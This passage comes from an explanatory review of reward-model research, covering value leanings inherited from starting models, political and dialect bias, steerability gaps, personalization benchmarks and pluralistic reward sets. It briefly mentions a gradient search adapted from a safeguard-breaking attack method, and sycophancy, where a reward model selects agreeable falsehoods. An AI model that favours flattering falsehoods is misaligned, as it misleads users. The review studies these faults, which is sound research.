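If reward models inherit these leanings, the starting models should show them too. A starting model doesn't produce scores, but it does assign a probability to each possible next word. The team compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on 82 nouns from the two lists. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher as answers to the positive questions, Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed for the negative questions. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so at least part of the difference existed before any training on instructions or preferences.

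They then turned the difference between two language models into a reward. Solving the exponential tilt, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, for the score gives

$$\text{score}(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

where π₁ is the original model's probability for response y and π₂ the trained model's. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log ratio alone determines the ranking. The formula also works for two models that nobody derived from each other, provided both give every response some probability. It then gives the reward that would turn the first model into the second, called the implicit reward. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, a high implicit reward marks an answer that Llama gives more often than Gemma.

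Log ratios can be enormous for tokens that neither model would write, so the team multiplied each ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for that token.

| Reply | Gemma's probability | Llama's probability | Log ratio | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.03 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.38 |
| "Love" | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.4 | −0.69 |
| a scrap of code | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 11.5 | practically 0 |

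The weighted ratio ranks "Freedom" first, whereas the plain ratio would rank the scrap of code first. As a check, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When the prompts had the same format as in training, the weighted ratio ranked those ten words as its top ten.

For the real models, "Freedom" had the highest value of about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. The team repeated this for 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in all of them, and the gap generally grew with model size.

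This is the same evidence as the word probabilities in another form, but it covers more tokens and more models. The pattern is less clear further down the list. "Friend", a communion word, had the sixth-highest value on the Llama side, and many other entries were fragments such as "Har", which could begin either "Harmony" or "Hard work".

### Training on identical data

The ten public reward models differ in developer, data and size as well as starting model, and two of the four Gemma-based ones are versions of the same product. The strongest evidence for inheritance therefore comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same 77,000 comparisons and settings for both. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and ran the full token search on it.

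The gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved copy. Training on the comparisons narrowed it over the next few thousand steps, but the narrowing stopped about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

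The team trained reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different preference dataset. The gap shrank as the amount of data grew, but the source of the data made little difference. They estimate that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, which is more than OpenAI used for WebGPT or released from its summarization project.

The figure of 100,000 applies to one pair of starting models. When the team added Qwen2.5-3B as a third, its reward model leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's. Training did not narrow the gap, and after about 100,000 comparisons Qwen's reward model still differed from both others. Two public reward models by another team, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, also showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to generate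 text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

The experiment's design limits how far its results extend. The team used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training every weight might erase more of the starting model's influence. The curves for individual runs come from a single question. The comparisons were general-purpose, and few set freedom against friendship. A smaller set chosen to contrast the two might close the gap sooner, but the team did not test this.

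Factors other than the starting model also influence a reward model's values. Fein and colleagues found that two reward models built from the same Llama model differed almost twofold in how often they accepted a user's wrong suggestion. Some of the starting model's preferences also disappear. In the 2025 study, "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the most likely answers from pretrained Gemma models, but none was near the top for the instruction-tuned versions or the reward models.

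### Whose survey answers score highest

Words like "freedom" and "love" are much less specific than positions on actual issues. Yang instead used opinion surveys to test seven open reward models, most of them in 2024. One source was a set of 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups.

The method converts scores into a distribution of opinion. If a reward model scores a question's three ordered answers 1, 0.5 and 0, taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total gives 51%, 31% and 19%. The method then compares this distribution with a group of people's answers, for example 20%, 30% and 50%. The distance between the two distributions is the smallest total movement needed to turn one into the other, where each amount of probability moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Here the distance is 0.62.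 Dividing it by the largest possible distance, 2, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment of 0.69. The final figure is the average alignment over all questions.

Overall alignment with people depended mostly on the reward model. On a second dataset, where people from many countries had rated chatbot conversations, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the ranking of groups by alignment was largely similar across the seven models. For the American groups, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67, with 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties. The groups that fitted best included people earning under $30,000 and people who gave their party as "Other". Some religious groups and people with the most extreme political views fitted worst. Yang sums up the best-fitting respondents as Southerners with less formal education,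 although the correlation among education groups was only 0.42.

The measure may be producing some of this pattern. If a reward model gives all three answers the same score, its distribution is one-third each. Its alignment would then be a perfect 1 with an evenly divided group, but about 0.63 with a group that answered 80%, 15% and 5%. Reward models whose scores differ little between the options will therefore seem to align better with groups that lack strong shared views. That would explain why people at the political extremes fitted poorly, and why different reward models agreed on the ranking.

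The conversion also depends on the size of the scores, which best-of-n ignores. For best-of-n, it matters more whose favourite answer gets the highest score.

Yang also tested whether describing a group in the prompt, in three different ways, would move the scores towards that group's opinions. The effects were very small, and most reward models matched a group's opinions better without the description.

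On two tests of stereotypes, the seven models had no common leaning. UltraRM, for example, did well on questions where the right answer was often that there was too little information. But when it scored sentences that completed a description of someone, it usually put the stereotyped sentence above the one that contradicted the stereotype. Three of the others did not reliably score even sensible sentences above irrelevant ones, which suggests that they were too weak for the test to measure their values.

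### Political statements

A more direct test of political lean is to score opposing statements on the same issue. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, matched in topic, style and length. Three open reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was stronger in the larger models, though these also differed in training data.

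To look for the source of this political lean, the team trained new reward models without human preference data, using only pairs of true and false statements about everyday facts, science and Wikipedia entries. They tested three sizes of starting model on four datasets, and left-leaning statements scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations.

Political content in the training data can't explain much of this lean. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and the team removed what they found. They also tested whether true statements and left-leaning statements are worded similarly, for example with fewer negations. A simple model that saw only short runs of words reproduced the lean on one of the four datasets but not on the other three. Christian and colleagues suggest that such biases likely come from pretraining, which would fit these results, but they did not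 measure political lean themselves.

The lean also varied by issue. It was strong on climate and energy, but on taxation both kinds of reward model scored the right-leaning statement higher. A single left-right figure doesn't show these differences, which would matter to a user asking about tax. GPT-3.5 may have written one side's statements more persuasively, even though the statements were matched.

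These results seem to conflict with Yang's, in which people in the American South with less education were among the best represented. Both studies included UltraRM and a DeBERTa-based reward model from OpenAssistant, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the difference. If groups score higher on Yang's measure partly because their members disagree with each other, the two findings are compatible, and Fulay and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence of which position scores higher.

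### Dialect

A reward model can also treat people unequally because of how they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules of grammar and pronunciation to convert 1,843 RewardBench comparisons from mainstream American English into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested then picked the better response less often, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was significant for 12 of them. Best-of-n would presumably select somewhat worse responses for people who write in this dialect.

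It is much less clear whether reward models penalize the dialect itself. On the converted text, all 17 gave mainstream versions higher scores, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. But speakers had rated the naturalness of text converted by some of the same rules at only 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have been penalizing unnatural writing. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine significantly favoured African American Language. This comparison is also limited, because the team scored the pairs without any prompt.

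*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) applied token search to dialect. As answers to what the greatest thing ever is, tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "lil" and "wanna", scored higher than tokens found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". In a second test, ten reward models scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems in standard and dialect versions. Which version scored higher depended on the type of problem, and the differences were small. In one Llama-based family, the preference also switched from the standard version to the dialect after instruction tuning.

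Neither test gives much evidence about which replies best-of-n would select. "Calculate" is a bad answer to the question in any dialect, so the first result may reflect subject matter more than dialect. The second test compares scores across two differently worded prompts, which best-of-n never does. But the contrast shows that a ranking of isolated words can disagree with scores given in context.

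### From single words to full replies

The agency and communion results come from one-word responses, and the main doubt about them is whether they apply to full responses. Developers train reward models on whole responses, so a one-word response is unlike most of what the models have learned to score. In a full response, accuracy, length and clarity also affect the score, so a small leaning towards words about independence could make little difference.

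Christian and colleagues also found some evidence in longer strings, using a method adapted from one that other researchers had built to break chatbots' safeguards. The method starts with an arbitrary string, uses the reward model's gradient to propose replacement tokens, and keeps swapping tokens to push the score up or down. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, it found a three-token reply, "LOVE" between formatting marks, that scored 9.0, about twice as high as the best single token. A similar reply with "LIFE" scored 9.4. When the question did not ask for one word, a longer string praising "authentic Love" scored 9.7.

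The 2026 sequel treats these searches as preliminary support for extending the single-word results to longer text. They show that "love" stays near the top for a Gemma-based model, but they are much weaker evidence of a difference between the Gemma and Llama families. Establishing that difference would require the same search on a matching Llama-based model. The highest-scoring strings were mostly ungrammatical, and a model generating candidates would be unlikely to write them.

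Christian and colleagues also argue that these leanings will affect the behaviour of language models trained with the reward models. Their evidence is the count of agency and communion words among the ten highest-scoring tokens. They did not train a language model against the reward models or run best-of-n, and no other study appears to have confirmed the agency and communion gap by either method.

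Researchers have run best-of-n with many reward models for other purposes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, all from the same sampling model, and measured performance on tasks such as mathematics, programming and factual questions. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with this performance. The closest test of values is *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which used 20 reward models to select from pools of 16 responses and ranked the models by how well their selections fitted cultural norms. The test was designed to check a benchmark and doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

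An experimenter could directly test whether a reward model's starting model affects the values expressed in the replies it selects. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons from different starting models would select from the same pools of replies to open questions, such as how to decide between two jobs. Raters who don't know which model selected each reply would then judge how much it stresses independence or relationships. Suppose one reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.1 with the stress on independence and the other's have no correlation with it. At n = 16, the two sets of selected replies would differ by about 0.18 standard deviations in how much they stress independence, and roughly 250 prompts would be enough to put that difference two standard errors from zero.

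## What the reward model picks against what the user asked for

A user who asked for something specific can get a poorly fitting reply for two reasons. The sampling model may not have generated a suitable reply, or the reward model may have scored another reply higher than a suitable one. Developers need to know which happened because the remedies differ.

### Three choices from one pool

An experimenter can separate the sampling model's failures from the reward model's by comparing three responses from the same pool: a random one, the reward model's choice, and the one closest to the user's target. The distance between the closest response and the target is the supply gap, because the sampling model did not generate anything closer. If the reward model's choice is farther from the target than the closest response, the extra distance is the choice gap. Comparing the reward model's choice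 with the random response shows whether selection helped at all.

Suppose a researcher wants a method explained to colleagues over lunch, in technical but casual language. The target is a reading difficulty of 0.7 and a formality of 0.3, both on scales from 0 to 1. The pool of responses below is invented, and the last column gives each response's straight-line distance from the target.

| Response | Difficulty | Formality | Score | Distance |
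|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.50 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| T | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.40 |

A random response is on average 0.35 away from what the user asked for. The closest response, S, is 0.14 away, but the reward model picks R, which is 0.50 away. The supply gap is therefore 0.14, and the choice gap is 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36. The user would have done better on average with a random draw, and a better sampling model would not have fixed the main problem, which is the reward model's choice.

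The supply gap is meaningful only for a stated n, since a larger pool will usually contain a closer response. If the distances are noisy, the response that measures closest will tend to be one whose distance was underestimated, so an experimenter should measure it again by another method. A response can also be close without being good, as in the egg example, where "It depends." met the five-word limit without answering the question. The experimenter therefore has to either include correctness in the target or exclude responses that fail a basic standard from the comparison.

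### What the sampling model can supply

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured supply without a reward model. They asked language models to rewrite passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot synopses. They used four formulas to measure each text's reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity (how varied its vocabulary is) and length, and scaled each measure so that the middle 95% of source texts ran from 0 to 1. Each text and each request is therefore a point with four coordinates. Each of the 2,048 requests asked for changes in three attributes and left the fourth alone. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

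The steering error is the distance between the requested point and the rewrite. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a fraction of the requested change. Side effects are the movement perpendicular to that direction, as a fraction of the total movement.

For example, suppose a text starts at a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty falls 0.1 short of the requested increase of 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.25. Formality changes by 0.3 out of a total movement of 0.42, so the side effects are 0.71. The steering error is 0.32, nearly all of it from the change in formality.

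The study's results were close to that example. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side effects of any model, at 0.718, which means its typical rewrite moved at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for attribute levels picked at random. Larger models judged the size of a change better, but their side effects hardly improved. When a prompt asked for harder text and did not mention formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when a request moved both attributes the same way and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions, as in the lunch example. All the models in the study are now more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

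They then ran best-of-n using steering error to select the response. This is the third choice in the three-way comparison, so the remaining error is entirely the supply gap. With Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-4 had a median steering error of 0.404, lower than the best single-response result of any model they tested (0.429, from GPT-4.1). The small model could therefore produce suitable rewrites, but seldom did. Each doubling of n lowered the median by at most 0.031, so after the five doublings from 4 to 128, the median error was still at least 0.25.

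Reinforcement learning addresses the supply gap by changing what the model writes. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce steering error in a simpler setting with two attributes, difficulty and formality, where each request asked to change one of them. The averages in the table, taken over 1,024 requests, are not comparable with the four-attribute medians above.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
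|---|---|---|---|
| One response, original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best-of-128, original model | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

A single response from the trained model was closer to the target than the best of 128 from the original model. A rewrite that changes nothing has a miscalibration of 1, so the original model's 0.986 suggests that it tended to edit too little. It returned the source text word for word for 13% of requests, which keeps side effects low but doesn't do what the user asked. The trained model never returned the text unchanged. Its side effects were slightly worse than the original's, so nearly all the improvement came from making changes of about the right size.

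Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two attributes easier to control independently. Before training, side effects averaged 0.216 when a request moved both attributes the same way and 0.330 when it moved them in opposite directions. After training, the averages were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap closed mostly because side effects increased for requests that moved both attributes the same way.

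### Whether reward models follow a profile

Selecting by steering error requires a numerical target, which users rarely supply. A reward model would have to work from what the user has written or from a stored description of the user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models do this.

The test has 288 artificial users. Each combines one of 18 sets of values, taken from real respondents to the World Values Survey, with one of 16 sets of style preferences covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. For each of 24 questions, such as "Should I believe in God?", GPT-4o wrote two answers leaning towards opposite values, then rewrote both in contrasting styles. Some pairs of answers differ only in values, some only in style, and some in both. When they differ in both, either one answer matches the user's values and style, or one matches the values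 and the other the style. This gives 165,888 comparisons. The six models tested were two trained reward models from the Skywork series and four general language models acting as judges.

With the user's full profile, about 200 statements of value and four of style, the best judge picked the right answer just under 75% of the time, up from 42% with no profile. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99%. That figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given the relevant statements. Even so, it shows that the answers contained enough information to choose correctly, so the difficulty lies in finding the few relevant statements in the full profile. One profile said that God was unimportant in the user's life but that children should learn religious faith. GPT-4.1-Mini chose the answer favouring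 faith when it judged directly, and the intended answer when it first reasoned through the profile step by step.

The two trained reward models, which matter most for best-of-n, did much worse. With the full profile, they were right only about 56–63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Ghate and colleagues also recorded what the models chose without a user profile. All six favoured answers in which God was unimportant, national pride was low and authority deserved less respect. Most favoured longer, colder and more difficult prose, although Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured short answers. Adding a profile did not fully remove these leanings. Accuracy was one or two points higher for users with secular values than for other users, and about three points lower on pairs that varied warmth than on pairs that varied other styles.

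A much larger effect appeared when the models had to choose between an answer that matched the user's values and one that matched only their preferred style. If the instructions gave no priority, all six models chose style more often, by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 for one of the Skywork models. Cutting the profile to four statements of each kind did not change the pattern. Neither choice is strictly a mistake when the user has not ranked values and style. The styles were also easier to tell apart than the values. Long answers averaged 218 words and short ones 49, while on abortion the "wrong" answer was sometimes just more neutral. Even so, a user who mentions both a belief and a preference for short answers would probably get a short answer, even if it did not reflect the belief.

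Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of what that person wanted covered. A language model wrote one answer to meet the list and one to avoid it. The best of the general-purpose and personalized reward models they tested picked the answer written to meet the list 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. In the main test, the reward models saw the question but not the person's history, so the score mostly measures how far general taste coincides with individual taste. It may also overstate how well they judge individual taste, because human raters scored the rejected answers about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of five on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model could often pick the right answer by choosing the one that was better in general.

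Accuracy on pairs was a poor guide to best-of-n performance. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select from pools of 16 answers and had a larger language model judge the selected answers against each person's list. The reward models' ranking by pair accuracy had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking by these judgments. Rankings from two older benchmarks correlated even less, at 0.09, but with only six models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

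### When the score opposes the request

Selection makes the response fit the request worse when the reward model favours the opposite of what the user asked for, as with formality in the lunch example, but not when the model's scores simply don't depend on the request.

Suppose the score and the fit to the target have a correlation of −0.2 within a pool. By the shift formula given earlier, the best-of-16 winner's fit then averages 0.2 × 1.77, or about 0.35, standard deviations below that of a random draw, and the best-of-64 winner's fit averages 0.47 below.

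The effect on any one reply is modest and would be hard for a user to notice, since the best-of-16 winner would fit worse than a random draw about 60% of the time. The shortfall is larger when the winner is compared with the closest of the 16 responses. If fit is normally distributed, that response is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the choice gap between it and the winner 2.12. Only 0.35 of that gap comes from the conflict. The other 1.77 would occur with any reward model whose scores were unrelated to the target.

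Averages over users can hide the problem. If the correlation is +0.2 for 80% of users and −0.2 for the other 20%, best-of-16 improves fit by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A developer who looked only at that average would conclude that selection works, even though 20% of users would be better off without it.

The cautious selection rules described earlier reduce the loss but cannot produce a gain. They deal with scores that mislead at the top of the ranking, whereas here a higher score goes with a worse fit at every level. Any rule that favours higher scores therefore favours worse fits, and the best n is 1. For example, choosing at random from the top half of a large pool gives an average score 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and so an average fit 0.16 below the mean. Penalties for unfamiliar responses use information other than the score, but none of it concerns the target,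 and they would make the fit worse for a user who wants something unusual.

Returning the lowest-scoring response would improve this user's fit by 0.35, but it would also favor broken replies, because the score reflects correctness and clarity too. The selection rule needs to account for what the user asked for.

### Putting the target in the reward model's input

Describing the user or the request in the reward model's input is the obvious way to supply that knowledge, but the evidence so far is discouraging for reward models not trained to use such descriptions. Yang found that describing a demographic group barely moved the scores towards that group's opinions. Ma and colleagues found that adding a person's past questions to the input lowered accuracy.

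They got better results by training a second model, which they call a planner, to read the history and the current question and write out what this person would probably want covered. With that list in place of the raw history, reward models regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than they had been with no history. This fits Ghate and colleagues' result, since a short list of relevant wishes is much easier to use than a long profile.

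The reward model can also learn what the user prefers from examples. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained one to read between one and 16 sample comparisons before it scores a response. New samples change the ranking without further training. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as they added samples. In another test, on moral dilemmas, they reversed some of the sample choices and checked whether the model's own choices reversed in proportion. The model's choices matched the proportion of reversed samples more closely than those of a language model acting as judge.

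Their training loss limits how much a few samples can prove. The model gives each response a utility, which works like an ordinary score, and a measure of confidence. A penalty pulls its predictions towards even odds, and the penalty weakens as the number of samples N grows. For a single comparison, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the labeled choice is

$$\frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda}$$

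where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, that is 67% after one sample and 94% after 16. This moderation would not in itself change which response best-of-n returns, but a developer could use the confidence to decide when to fall back on a general ranking.

A user would have to make the comparisons, or the developer would have to collect them from past use. A few choices can also have several explanations. Someone who picked the shorter reply four times may dislike long replies, or may have been reading on a phone.

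### Scoring attributes separately

When attributes are measurable, the program can compute each response's distance from the target instead of using a single score, as Chang and colleagues' best-of-n does. It can also use the reward model as a filter. In the lunch example, a program that drops every response scoring below 0.5 and returns the remaining response closest to the target would return S.

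Users often want a particular level of an attribute, such as a summary of about 100 words. Scoring responses by their distance from the requested levels can capture this, but the more common method of adding up weighted attribute scores cannot. A weight on formality always favours either more or less of it, so no weight can express a target of "about 0.3".

Selection is gentler than training, but neither protects an attribute that the developer doesn't measure. In the reinforcement learning experiment, training on miscalibration alone more than doubled the side effects, and training on side effects alone left the model further from the target than before. The measures can also mislead. The standard formula for reading difficulty counts syllables per word and words per sentence, so a rambling sentence in a large pool may be selected as "difficult" prose. Values are even harder to measure,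 because no formula captures how respectful of tradition an answer is, and a learned scorer brings back the problem of what the scorer has learned.

### Sets of reward models

Two people can type the same prompt and want opposite replies. If 70% of people prefer reply X to reply Y, a single reward model that has learned this correctly scores X higher, and best-of-n returns X to everyone whenever X and Y are the two highest-scoring candidates.

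Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer one equals the share of people who do. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares. On the 70–30 pair, a single reward model has an error of at least 0.09, because its share can only be 0 or 1. Three equally weighted models, two of which favour X, have an error of about 0.001.

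Such sets of reward models can be small. Suppose a developer built a reward model for each of k randomly chosen people, matching that person's preferences exactly. The share of models favouring X would have a variance of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share of people favouring X. This variance is at most 1/(4k), so 25 models are enough to keep the expected squared error to 0.01 or less, however many people there are. Halpern and colleagues prove a result of this form, with the number of models proportional to 1 over the permitted error.

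They also prove that if P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt. In practice, they add models one at a time, training each on the disagreement that the existing ones fail to reproduce and then readjusting the weights. They tested this on four datasets with several judgements per comparison. The judgements came from people in three datasets and from other models' scores in the fourth. Two to four reward models matched the split of opinion better than any single ranking could, and improvement tapered off at around six.

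For best-of-n, the method needs no additional samples because every reward model in the set scores the same pool and selects its highest-scoring response. The program can show the user all the selected responses, let the user choose one reward model, or pick one at random by weight. To check that the models in each set differ, Halpern and colleagues had them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were distinct, and they were most alike for the summarization data, where people also agreed with each other most.

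The models do not correspond to actual groups of people, because the training data contain only the split on each pair, and many different populations produce the same splits. This matters for best-of-n in particular because it returns only the reply ranked first. Suppose half of all users rank three replies X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts Y first. A set of six models, one for each possible order, also splits evenly on every pair, but two of those models would return Y. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons cannot determine who prefers which reply in a larger set.

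### Shared limits and the user's wishes

A closer match to the user's wishes is not always better. Some users will ask for instructions that endanger other people, and their satisfaction with the reply doesn't justify giving it. Others want agreement with something false, and a reward model that fitted their wishes perfectly would select the most agreeable falsehood among the candidate replies. Sharma and colleagues studied this behaviour as a fault. Halpern and colleagues think a common standard is reasonable for safety, where people's judgements mostly agree. They also deliberately keep their sets of reward models small, because a separate model for each person could reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

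A system that selects replies by a user's religion and politics has to store them in a profile. Ghate and colleagues argue that it should do so only with explicit permission and let users inspect and delete what it holds. They also warn that whoever controls the profile could use the same technique, which shows users only the selected replies, to push people towards an ideology.

The case for following the user is strongest when the request affects no one else. A short answer or a casual tone harms no one, and a default that overrides such requests makes the product worse. For values, the argument is that the reward model's own preferences are not neutral. Christian and colleagues traced some of a reward model's leanings to its starting model, which no user chose. In the survey data behind EVALUESTEER, the largest group of respondents, 41%, held traditional values and put security before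 self-expression. The reward models leaned the opposite way on both, towards a combination that describes 29% of respondents. A single shared standard built from such models would serve the larger group worse.

A program can apply both principles in order, first discarding every response that breaks a shared limit and then returning the remaining response closest to the target. Adding safety and fit into one total is riskier, because a close enough fit could outweigh a violation. But filtering can leave no responses to choose from. If one response in ten passes, a pool of 16 will contain no passing response 19% of the time, and the program must then draw more or decline.

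The filter should cover dangerous instructions but not sentence length. It is harder to decide whether it should cover answers about abortion or religion. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population's views. They add that an answer that looks neutral can still be slanted, and that too many refusals make a system less useful.
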